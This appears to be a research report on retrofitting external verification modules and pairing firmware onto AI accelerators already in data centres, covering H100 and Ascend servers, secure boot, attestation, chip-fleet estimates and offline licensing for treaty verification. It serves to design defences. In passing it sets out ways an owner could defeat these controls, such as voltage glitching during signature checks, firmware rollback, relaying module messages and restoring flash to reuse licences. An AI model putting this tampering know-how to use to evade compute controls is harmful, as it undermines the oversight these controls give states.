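# Retrofitting external verification modules onto AI accelerators already in use

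## What a retrofit has to add to a chip that was not designed for it

An AI accelerator is a processor made for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Data centres already run millions of these chips, including NVIDIA's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910 series. Because the most advanced AI systems need very large numbers of them, researchers have proposed that states could use the chips to check an agreement on AI, such as a limit on the computation used in a single training run. A chip designed for this purpose would report to a verifier's device or stop working without one. The chips already in use lack this feature. A retrofit tries to add it by attaching an external verification module to the chip, its board or its server. The module is a separate device that records or restricts what the chip does, so that someone other than the chip's owner can check.

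In cryptographic terms, the party that has to show it complies with the agreement is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. Under a treaty between states, each side would usually be both. The prover owns the chips and keeps them in its buildings, so it has the time, tools and privacy to tamper with any module the verifier attaches.

### An H100 server, part by part

Servers usually hold eight accelerators of this class. NVIDIA's own model, the DGX H100, is 36 centimetres high and weighs up to 130 kilograms. Its user guide lists its parts, including eight H100 chips, which NVIDIA calls GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. According to NVIDIA (2022), each chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are next to the silicon. They hold 80 gigabytes in all, which the chip can read at about 3 terabytes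 per second. The HBM stores the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results of the calculation, so anyone who can read it learns a great deal about the job.

Data leaves the chip by two routes, NVLink and PCIe. NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, joins the eight GPUs through four switch chips and gives each GPU 900 gigabytes per second. PCIe, the standard bus in ordinary computers, provides 128 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The GPU uses PCIe to receive work from two Intel processors, which run the operating system and NVIDIA's driver, and to reach the network cards. Eight of these cards, one for each GPU, carry traffic to other servers, while two more handle storage and administration. Data the eight GPUs exchange over NVLink never reaches a network card, so a device on the network cables cannot observe it.

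The server also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own network port and lets data centre staff manage the machine remotely. Through the BMC, a technician can normally access power control, temperatures, the inventory of GPUs, performance counters and firmware updates, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper on the H100's generation (Hopper) and its successor. Six 3.3-kilowatt power supplies feed the server, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. At least three of them must work for the server to start; with fewer, only the BMC comes up.

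Almost every part mentioned so far runs firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls a device. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, lists separate version numbers for the BMC, the start-up code of the Intel processors, the power supplies, the PCIe switches and the disk drives. The tray that holds the GPUs has seven entries, including the GPU's start-up firmware, the NVLink switches and a chip that checks other chips' firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* includes firmware for the network cards. Some of this code comes from other companies. For example, Broadcom makes the PCIe switches on the motherboard tray, and Delta makes some of the power supplies.

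Replacing firmware is routine maintenance. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, an administrator downloads the files from a support portal, installs them through the BMC or the operating system, and restarts the machine. A few components use the new firmware only after someone cuts mains power to the whole server. NVIDIA says the July 2026 update takes about 11 minutes for the GPU tray and 69 to 85 minutes for the motherboard tray.

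### The same parts in an Ascend server

Huawei's servers follow a similar design. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* describes an older-generation machine with eight Ascend processors, four of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 processors instead of Intel ones, and up to two PCIe slots. The machine has four 3-kilowatt power supplies and draws at most 5.6 kilowatts. Each Ascend 910 has 32 gigabytes of HBM. The server's eight 100-gigabit-per-second network ports use RoCE, which lets one machine read and write another's memory over Ethernet. Huawei (2021) advertises 2.56 petaFLOPS for the whole server at 16-bit precision (a petaFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations per second), or 0.32 per chip, which is about a third of the figure NVIDIA announced for the H100.

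Huawei's counterpart to NVLink is called HCCS, and it connects chips differently in different products. For the later A2 generation, Huawei's *Atlas 200T A2 Box16/Atlas 200I A2 Box16 Heterogeneous Subrack* describes sixteen processors in two rings of eight, with no data exchanged between the rings. For the A3 generation, Huawei's *A200T A3 Box8 SuperPoD/Atlas 800I A3 SuperPoD/Atlas 800T A3 SuperPoD* describes servers with eight modules of two processors each. A treaty that requires one verification module per chip would therefore have to define what counts as a chip.

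The management controller in at least the Atlas 800T A2 is Huawei's own iBMC. Huawei's *Node Fault Code Reference Documents* points to a manual of iBMC alarms for that server. According to Huawei's *Atlas 800 Inference Server (Model 3000) 23.0.0 Ascend Software Installation Guide 01*, the firmware on an Ascend processor includes a small operating system and the software that controls start-up and power consumption. The designers of a retrofit would want to make start-up and power conditional on a module, but it is unclear whether anyone but Huawei could change these functions.

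### Secure boot, rollback protection and attestation

Installing firmware on these machines is easy, but *secure boot* lets only the maker decide what it contains. The maker signs each firmware file with a private key. What the chip needs to check the signature is built in at the factory, in fuses or read-only memory that nobody can rewrite. When the power comes on, a small fixed program checks the first file. If the signature is right, the file runs and checks the next one, and so on; if it is wrong, start-up stops. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, the H100's start-up checks run roughly from a checking chip on the board, where there is one, to three small controllers on the GPU itself.

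Secure boot makes it hard for either the owner or the verifier to install their own firmware, so code that makes an H100 depend on a module needs NVIDIA's signature. Someone with physical access to the chip may still be able to defeat secure boot. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the most common attack, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On a chip without suitable defences, this can make the check pass when it should fail.

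A signature check does not stop an owner who dislikes the new firmware from reinstalling last year's version, which also has a valid signature. *Rollback protection* prevents this by storing a minimum version number in secure memory and refusing to start any firmware below it. A firmware retrofit is worth little without this protection. NVIDIA has something of the kind on Hopper, but its extent is unclear. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use the GPU's security mode with firmware 1.8.0 or later that a return to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". That could mean that the hardware blocks the older version, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who tries to install it.

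*Attestation* is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the firmware it is running. The chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and a remote verifier checks the result against the maker's records to confirm that the chip is, for example, a genuine H100 with a given firmware version. The H100 produces such statements as part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from whoever operates the server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the owner first switches the mode on, then the driver and the GPU agree on a shared encryption key, and then the GPU delivers its attestation report. Only after that may the customer's programs run.

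NVIDIA designed its confidential computing mode for a different purpose than treaty verification. In confidential computing, the party using the chip wants the check because it distrusts the operator. Under a treaty, the user and the operator may be the same state, which would have good reason to leave the mode off. Nertney and Mandakolathur also say that the mode does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks", which are the attacks to expect from a state that has the chips in its own buildings. The mode also interferes with some kinds of inspection. It disables the performance counters and reduces the information available to the BMC, and Petrie and Aarne add that in its current form it blocks other makers' devices from reading the GPU's memory.

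Huawei's *Secure Boot* describes a comparable scheme, in which Kunpeng servers check each layer of start-up code against a fingerprint of Huawei's key in the processor's fuses. The checks on the basic start-up firmware are mandatory, while those on the operating system's loader are off by default. All this concerns the host processors and the BMC. In a security white paper from September 2025, Huawei (2025) reports that the Ascend chips have their own protected execution environment and hardware root of trust, and that remote attestation is available on its platform. Older Ascend 910s may not all have these features.

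### Monitoring and gating

How strong a module has to be depends on how the prover might cheat. A prover that cheats covertly needs the verifier to keep believing that it is complying, because it loses most of what it hoped to gain once the verifier notices. It might secretly open a few casings, feed a module false readings, or run a forbidden job on a small part of a large cluster. A prover that cheats overtly no longer cares whether the verifier notices, and removes the modules openly, with or without announcing that it is leaving the agreement.

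Petrie and Aarne argue that a casing that shows signs of opening is enough to detect covert cheating, since nobody could tamper with a large number of devices and expect all of them to escape notice. Evidence of tampering does not stop an owner who cheats overtly, so in that case the casing has to disable the chip before the owner can get around the rules.

A module can either monitor a chip or gate it. *Monitoring* means recording what the chip does without being able to stop it, as a power meter on the supply cable does. *Gating* means making the chip's operation depend on the module's permission, as when firmware halts the chip unless a fresh authorisation arrives every few weeks. Monitoring supports claims about the past, such as that a cluster ran no training job above the agreed size last month, but it deters violations only to the extent that other states would act on what it reveals.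 Gating supports promises about the future because the restriction still applies if the owner changes its mind.

An external module can directly control whether a chip runs only if the chip is made to depend on it. An unmodified H100 starts when it has power and firmware signed by NVIDIA, and it computes when a driver sends it work over PCIe. Neither step requires a signal from a module. A module in the server may measure the power draw, copy the network traffic or perhaps read the memory, but the chip keeps working if the owner removes the module, because the firmware doesn't check for it. An outside device can stop a chip indirectly by cutting its electricity or blocking its network connection. This works only while the chip stays connected through that device, and an owner who no longer minds being detected can move the chip to another server. To control the chip directly, a retrofit has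 to either change something inside it, in practice by installing firmware that pairs it with one particular module, or lock the chip and module together in a casing that ruins the chip if someone tries to remove it.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal to place a small, trustworthy processor beside each accelerator took its present shape in 2024 as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets two requirements. Any technical way of bypassing the compliance check must leave the device permanently inoperable, even if the attacker has highly sophisticated tools, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo's design has four layers: a secure processor that checks whether a job complies with the rules;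 the inputs for that check, such as a clock and the instructions on their way to the accelerator; tamper detection with a means of disabling the chip (the memo suggests nanothermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to destroy it); and a power source that works during a mains failure.

These are requirements for gating. The memo's reason for gating is that law ordinarily punishes after the fact, but if a violation led to a catastrophe, there might be nobody left in a position to punish. Someone who expects violations to build up slowly, over months of training that other states could notice and respond to, can accept monitoring instead.

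*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report published later the same month, places the secure processor between the accelerator and everything outside it, so that the processor can inspect, encrypt or block all data going in or out. A single tamper-proof casing encloses both. If the processor did not install an update at regular intervals, for instance every three months, it would block the chip. One objection is that whoever issues the updates could impose any restriction at all. In response, Petrie and colleagues propose that each update carry the signatures of a set number of authorised parties, and that owners keep the right to fall back on a minimal set of rules, perhaps only a limit on how many chips may work together.

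All of this concerned chips not yet built. The three-part report of April 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, gives much more room to existing chips. In its technical part, Petrie and Aarne want a system that is ready for large-scale use by 2027, works with different makes of accelerator, and if possible is quick to install, in case states reach a treaty without years of preparation. They roughly guess that owners would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires it, and 20 percent with high-level political support. They then compare four routes.

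Integrated hardware, on the accelerator's circuit board or in the chip itself, offers the best security and the fullest access to data, but it is slow to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add the changes to all leading designs. Using an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the makers had begun in April 2025, older chips would stop mattering for that work between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The estimate assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at the same rate; if growth slows, older chips will stay relevant for longer.

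Software is the quickest way to retrofit a chip. Programs on the host processors can keep a signed record of the code and data that went into a training run, and confidential computing makes the record hard to forge. But the owner can still run other software that keeps no record, so this method can monitor how the chip is used but can't block any use. Petrie and Aarne think it may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, but probably not secure against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access.

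Modified firmware could go further by requiring occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator for the chip to keep working. That authorisation could depend on evidence that past use kept to the rules. This would restrict use without any new hardware, but it relies on the chip's existing protection and on the maker's willingness to sign the modified firmware. Petrie and Aarne note that several companies supply programmable components for each accelerator system, so the accelerator's designer need not be the only one who can help.

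Retrofitted hardware is a separate device that plugs into a free slot or replaces an existing part, such as the network card or the management controller. Petrie and Aarne say the main reasons to want it are that it shortens the wait and reduces dependence on accelerator designers. They add that it may matter most for countries that are not allowed to buy NVIDIA's newest chips and would need to add the capability to their existing accelerators quickly. However, an attacker can separate an added device from the accelerator more easily than a built-in one, and someone also has to guard the supply chain of the added parts. Petrie and Aarne propose to address separation with a secure enclosure that can itself be retrofitted. Pairing firmware would address the same problem by making the chip useless to its owner without the module, so a hardware retrofit that aims to do more than monitor is likely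 to need firmware signed by the chip's maker.

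## Counting the chips already in use and sorting them for retrofit

Before anyone can order modules or write firmware, a retrofit programme has to know how many chips it must reach, which models they are and who holds them. Chip makers rarely disclose exact sales, so most public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company revenue, reported prices and analysts' estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, cites Epoch's total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. According to the study, Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company and attributed 1.12 million to China, which leaves 3.36 million with other or unknown owners.

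The total is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch normally uses, rather than in chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure also supports this reading. It is close to the sum of Epoch's estimates for NVIDIA chips officially sold to China (400,000 H100-equivalents) and Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 (710,000), but lower than the number of Huawei chips alone, which is about 1.25 million.

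The unit of counting matters because every physical chip or server needs a module, however slow it is. NVIDIA's H20, a version of the H100 cut down to satisfy American export controls, has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic power, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. ChinaTalk's figures for legally imported and domestically made chips in China add up to about 4.4 million chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A retrofit in China would therefore need about three times as many modules as an estimate based on H100-equivalents.

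### The fleet by maker and generation

Epoch's ownership data ran to the end of 2025, so the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents leaves out 2026, when sales grew fast. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship 5.9 million chips that year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million, worth 880,000. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's supplier also shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's own accelerators, in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Adding these to the 2025 total brings cumulative sales to about 47 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, without counting Amazon, AMD or the other two quarters of TPUs. As a rough check, Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales grow about 2.5 times a year,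 and a stock growing at that rate would have reached 50 million.

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200, outside China | 4.0–4.3 million | 4.0–4.3 million | to October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, outside China | 2.5–3.0 million | about 6–7.5 million | to October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| NVIDIA, all models | 5.9 million | 23 million | 2026 | Epoch AI |
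| NVIDIA H20, in China | 1.5 million | 0.22 million | 2024–2025 | ChinaTalk |
| NVIDIA A100, A800 and H800, in China | 0.44 million | 0.22 million | 2020–2023 | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 million | 0.71 million | 2024–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei Ascend, all models | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Nine smaller Chinese makers | 1.2 million | 0.20 million | mostly to 2025 | ChinaTalk |

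The ranges for NVIDIA come from a company statement and a revenue model. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million H100s and H200s and three million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's revenue model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A verifier who relied on public information could therefore be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips, even for the best-documented maker.

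The Ascend figures are much less certain. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates about 400,000 of the 910B and 50,000 of the 910C, a larger chip that joins two pieces of silicon. For 2025, estimates of total output range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 to about 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, because its work is more detailed, and estimates 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C. Epoch suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. In one analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate it knew of.

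Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 430,000 more 910Cs and about 1.07 million chips of the new 950 series in 2026. If that is right, Huawei will have made about 2.75 million Ascends in three years, including 1.7 million from the 910 series. These totals exclude the original Ascend 910 in older Atlas servers, because Epoch's data on Huawei begins in 2024.

### Owners and locations

A few companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. It puts CoreWeave, the largest of the specialised AI cloud companies, at about 852,000 and Elon Musk's xAI at about 550,000. Together, the seven companies held 15.7 million, the same amount that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as traced to an owner.

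Epoch AI divides NVIDIA's sales among the largest buyers mainly by their estimated shares of NVIDIA's revenue, and nobody traced individual chips. The 3.36 million under other owners are not necessarily hidden. Those owners include Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents, and dozens of smaller cloud companies. Some of the chips belong to national projects, which accounted for 15 percent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2025 and which the company associates mainly with Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

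This concentration helps a retrofit, since decisions by seven companies would cover over three quarters of the compute. But the companies that train the best-known models are often not among those seven. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a verifier would need the cloud company's permission to open a server and the developer's cooperation to understand the job running on it.

There is less public data on location. Epoch's ownership figures do not show which country a chip is in, and American companies often build abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had identified sites holding 15 percent of the world total. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered an estimated 44 percent, at 86 sites. One is an Ascend site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site has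 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

For China as a whole, ChinaTalk's central estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 900,000 came from domestic makers, 460,000 from legal imports, and perhaps 450,000 from smuggling. Chinese companies rent the remaining million or so in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. A verifier could reach those through the host country, even if China refused inspectors.

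### Building the inventory and checking it

Estimates from revenue can show whether a state's declaration is plausible, but a retrofit needs a list of individual chips. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, states bring most existing chips into the control regime by declaring them when they join. A usable declaration would give each chip's model, serial number, server, address and condition. It would also have to define what counts as one chip. Huang's total of six million Blackwell GPUs counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, and Huawei's 910C, which also combines two processors, could be double-counted in the same way.

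The verifier can compare the list with sales records. NVIDIA's records may not be enough, because its immediate customer is often a company that assembles servers and resells them. Epoch's figures have the same weakness because they are based on revenue that NVIDIA books when it delivers to that first customer. The verifier would have to trace each serial number through the assembler and any distributor to the final buyer. Comparing orders with the chips installed can expose a diversion. Epoch mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from NVIDIA.

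On site, inspectors count servers, open some of them and read the serial numbers. Someone can copy a printed label, so a signed attestation from the chip is better evidence where the chip can produce one, as the H100 can. Power use provides a separate check on the total. From CoreWeave's disclosures, Epoch calculates that an H100 or H200 needs about 1,470 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network. Ten thousand of them would draw nearly 15 megawatts at full load. But the same supply could run about 6,500 of the newer B300s, so a power reading gives an upper bound on how many chips of a given model a hall could be running, but doesn't identify the model.

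Inspectors can check a random sample of the entries on a list instead of opening every server. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance, *n* has to be about 3/*f*, so 300 checks are enough if one entry in a hundred is false. But in a fleet of four million, one percent is 40,000 chips, which is far too many to leave undetected. To have the same chance of finding at least one of 1,000 false entries among four million, inspectors would have to check about 12,000.

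Inspectors can find declared chips that don't exist by picking a sample of entries from the declaration and looking for the chips. This test won't catch an owner who leaves chips off the declaration, so inspectors also have to pick chips in the data hall and look them up in the declaration, and pick serial numbers from the sales records and ask to see those chips. The owner could also move the same servers from one site to the next between visits. Seals or simultaneous inspections would make this harder.

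Chips that are not yet running and chips that have supposedly left service are easy to overlook. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave held 79,000 GPUs at the end of 2025 that were waiting for electricity, and NVIDIA had $21 billion of inventory. Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals. A verifier should not subtract them either until someone has shown the dead chip or witnessed its destruction, because an owner could report a chip as scrapped after moving it to an undeclared site.

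### Sorting by maker, owner and site

A verifier's options for each listed chip depend on whether the maker will sign new firmware, whether the owner will allow someone to install firmware or devices, and whether the verifier can enter the site. The table gives the strongest remedy for each combination. In the table, a network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable so that a verifier can record it, and re-execution means running a sample of declared jobs again on separate hardware to check whether the results match.

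| Maker signs | Owner allows | Verifier can enter | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Firmware that pairs the chip with a module, and an enclosure around both. This allows gating. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Firmware that needs a new authorisation at intervals, with remote attestation. This allows gating, but the owner could tamper with the hardware unobserved. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Monitoring by attached modules, network taps and re-execution. Direct gating requires an enclosure that ruins the chip when someone opens it. |
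| No | Yes | No | Records from software that the owner runs, with attestation if the chip already supports it, or moving the chips to a site the verifier can enter. |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | Inspectors, cameras and power meters outside the servers, or switching the chips off under observation. |
| Yes or no | No | No | Sales records, satellite images and intelligence, and pressure on the owner through future supplies. |

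The maker's consent makes little difference if the owner refuses, because someone still has to load the firmware. For some chips, the maker and the owner are the same company. Google designs its TPUs and owned nearly all of them until it began to plan sales to outside customers, and Amazon designs the Trainium chips in its data centres. For an H20 in China, NVIDIA would have to sign the firmware and a Chinese company would have to install it, and their governments may not both agree. For an Ascend, Huawei would have to sign the firmware, and foreign verifiers would want to examine what it had signed. Owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to declare them.

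Owners can change a chip's place in the table by moving it. Koopmanschap and Barten's control regime starts with gathering all chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors have continuing access. If checks leave doubt about what a chip is doing, the owner switches it off and the verifier keeps confirming that it stays off. This needs no help from the chip's maker, but the owner loses all use of the chip and so has a reason to accept a module instead. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether external devices can cover every chip model that lacks its own security features.

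### Ageing, and when waiting is better

A programme could also leave old chips alone and wait for new ones built to support verification to outnumber them. Petrie and Aarne estimated that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They count the second part of that wait, the 2.7 to 3.9 years in which old chips lose their importance, from the launch of a new generation. Its length depends on how fast the world's stock of compute grows. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips that make up all of it today will make up about 8 percent after 2.7 years and 3 percent after 3.9. If it grew only 1.6-fold a year, reaching the same shares would take about twice as long.

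The A100 is old enough to test this estimate. NVIDIA first shipped it in June 2020 and its successor, the H100, in late 2022, so the A100 should have stopped mattering at the frontier between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. Epoch thinks Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of A100s before the export controls of October 2022. With ChinaTalk's figure of about 198,000 in China, that implies one to two million worldwide by then. Each has roughly a third of an H100's compute, so together they make up about one percent of the compute sold by the end of 2026. The combined share of the H100 and H200 is also falling, from about a fifth at the end of 2025 to about 9 percent a year later, two years after Blackwell's launch. Measured by share of compute, displacement is at least as fast as Petrie and Aarne expected.

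Displaced chips do not necessarily leave service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running, although their exact lifetime is disputed. Elsewhere it assumes a lifetime of three to six years. It also assumes that CoreWeave, whose fleet at the end of 2024 was almost entirely H100s and H200s, would retire nothing in 2026, because demand for older GPUs remained strong. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that many H100s will still be working in 2028. NVIDIA sold H100s and H200s until late 2025, so with a lifetime of three to six years, the last of them would stop running between 2028 and 2031.

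Whether such chips matter depends on what the treaty limits. If the aim is to watch whoever is building the largest models, the right measure is the chips' share of world compute. If the treaty sets a fixed limit on the size of a training run, their absolute speed matters instead, and an H100 is as fast in 2028 as it was when new. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and at 40 percent of that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the limit in 29 days. About 3,200 A100s could do the same. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, so a treaty may have to lower its limit over time, and old chips would then become more important.

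A retrofit is worth more than waiting if it arrives well before redesigned chips replace the old ones and while the old ones still have years of service left. If makers began redesigning their chips in December 2026 and a retrofit begun then took two years, the wait for new chips would end between the summer of 2030 and late 2034, so the retrofit would provide coverage 1.7 to 5.9 years earlier. An H100 bought in early 2023 would be almost six years old when its module arrived and hardly worth retrofitting. One bought in late 2025 might have three years left, and a Blackwell bought in late 2026 might have four. Since NVIDIA's sales in 2025 and 2026 come to more than ten million chips, over twice the number of H100s and H200s, most of the benefit of a retrofit would come from chips newer than the H100.

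Waiting is a worse option for Ascends. Huawei's yearly output, measured in H100-equivalents, grew by about two thirds from 2025 to 2026, while world output grew 2.5 times, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how fast Huawei's output can grow. Huawei is also still making the 910C, so the newest 910Cs will be only two years old at the end of 2028. If Chinese companies cannot buy enough new chips to replace their old ones, they have strong reason to keep 910Bs and 910Cs running for as long as the hardware lasts.

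## Firmware updates that pair a chip with a module

If a chip's maker is willing to sign new firmware and its owner is willing to install it, a retrofit can start with an update that cryptographically pairs the chip with a module. The chip then recognises only that module. Installing the update is routine, but preventing the owner from undoing it is much harder.

### The procedure, from key to permission

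When the module first powers up, it generates a private key, which never leaves the module, and a matching public key, which anyone may read. The verifier examines the module and signs a short certificate that ties this public key to one chip's serial number.

The maker then writes firmware that accepts permission only from a module with such a certificate. The firmware needs to contain only the verifier's public key, so the same version can run on every chip. Each chip can read its module's certificate from ordinary storage and check the verifier's signature whenever it starts. If the firmware instead contained the module's own public key, the maker would have to sign a separate version for every chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the nearest worked-out design, which puts a regulator's public key in the firmware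 so that nobody can change the key without invalidating the maker's signature.

The owner installs the update like any other and restarts the server. After secure boot, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the module. The module signs the number together with the chip's serial number and the amount of work the module permits. The chip checks the signature with the public key in the certificate and, if it is valid, starts accepting work. The owner can't reuse an old reply because the number is different each time.

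These messages pass through the host processor and its driver, which the owner controls. The owner can block the messages but cannot forge a reply, and blocking them achieves nothing if the chip stays off by default. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on an H100 in which NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypted the content of commands to the GPU but left most of the information about the command queue readable and open to change. A hostile host might therefore repeat, reorder or drop commands. The default matters because an outside order to stop could be lost this way, while a permission that expires by itself does not depend on a message arriving.

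Each permission covers a fixed amount of work or time. When it runs out, the chip sends a new challenge. If no valid reply comes, the firmware halts the chip or slows it until it is useless for training. Slowing the chip before halting it would give the owner time to save a job if the module had merely broken.

In the last step, the owner raises the minimum firmware version stored in the chip so that the old firmware no longer loads. This change is permanent, so a cautious owner would first try the new firmware on a few machines.

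Even if every step works, the module's reply proves only that the chip can communicate with its module. The owner could keep the module in another room and relay the messages. A time limit on replies would rule out a module in another city but probably not one in the next rack, because the driver's delays are longer than the time a signal takes to cross the data hall. An enclosure is therefore needed to keep the chip and module together.

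### Offline licensing

Petrie's design, *offline licensing*, needs no module. It was meant to help enforce American export controls by making a smuggled chip stop working once its licence ran out. The idea came from two reports published in January 2024, and Petrie worked out the simplest version that a firmware update could deliver.

A licence is a small file that lists one chip's identity, a licence number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs the file. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its storage and checks that the identity matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the cycle allowance is reasonable, and the signature is the regulator's. It then records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter, and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, and at zero the chip stops and looks for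 another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly measure time in use. The firmware doesn't have to recognise what kind of job is running, so the change is probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits NVIDIA introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work. Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year, compared with two to four years for a version in new hardware. The estimates are based on public documents, and the actual time depends on chip details that manufacturers keep secret.

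If the chip keeps its list of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the owner can restore an earlier copy and reuse a licence. Signing the list doesn't help, because the earlier copy has a valid signature too. The chip needs memory that changes in only one direction, such as fuses, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If every licence uses up one bit, 100 bits last more than eight years with monthly licences, under two years with weekly ones, and 100 days with daily ones.

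Petrie proposes that chips with no room to record licences send a random challenge each time they start and wait for the regulator's signed answer. Pairing uses the same exchange, but a module answers instead of a distant regulator. Because the module is on site, it can answer at once, even in a data centre with no outside connection. It can also contain the secure memory and battery-powered clock that the chip may lack. Pairing can therefore work on some of these chips, although they still need a little one-way memory to reject old firmware and modules that the verifier has since replaced.

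States may worry that whoever issues licences could switch off their data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that avoids this. A small set of the prover's own chips approves all licences, and the verifier monitors every message to and from them. The prover can then license any chip without the verifier's permission, but cannot do so secretly.

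### How much work one licence allows

A licence limits how much a chip can do before someone has to approve more. For *N* chips that each perform *R* operations per second at utilisation *u*, a licence of *T* seconds allows *N* × *R* × *u* × *T* operations. With the figures already used for the H100, about 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A 30-day licence (2.6 million seconds) therefore allows the cluster about 10^25 operations without supervision.

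| H100s in the cluster | One day | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Whether a monthly licence is too long depends on the treaty's compute limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than a month to exceed a limit of 10^26 operations per training run, but only about three days to exceed 10^24, the limit in the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

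The table assumes that the licences stop just after every chip has received a new one. If renewals are spread evenly over the month, the average chip has half its allowance left, and the cluster can still do about 5 × 10^24 operations. Petrie would like chips to store several licences so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt work, but each spare monthly licence would give a chip another month's allowance after the licences stop. Regulators could ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

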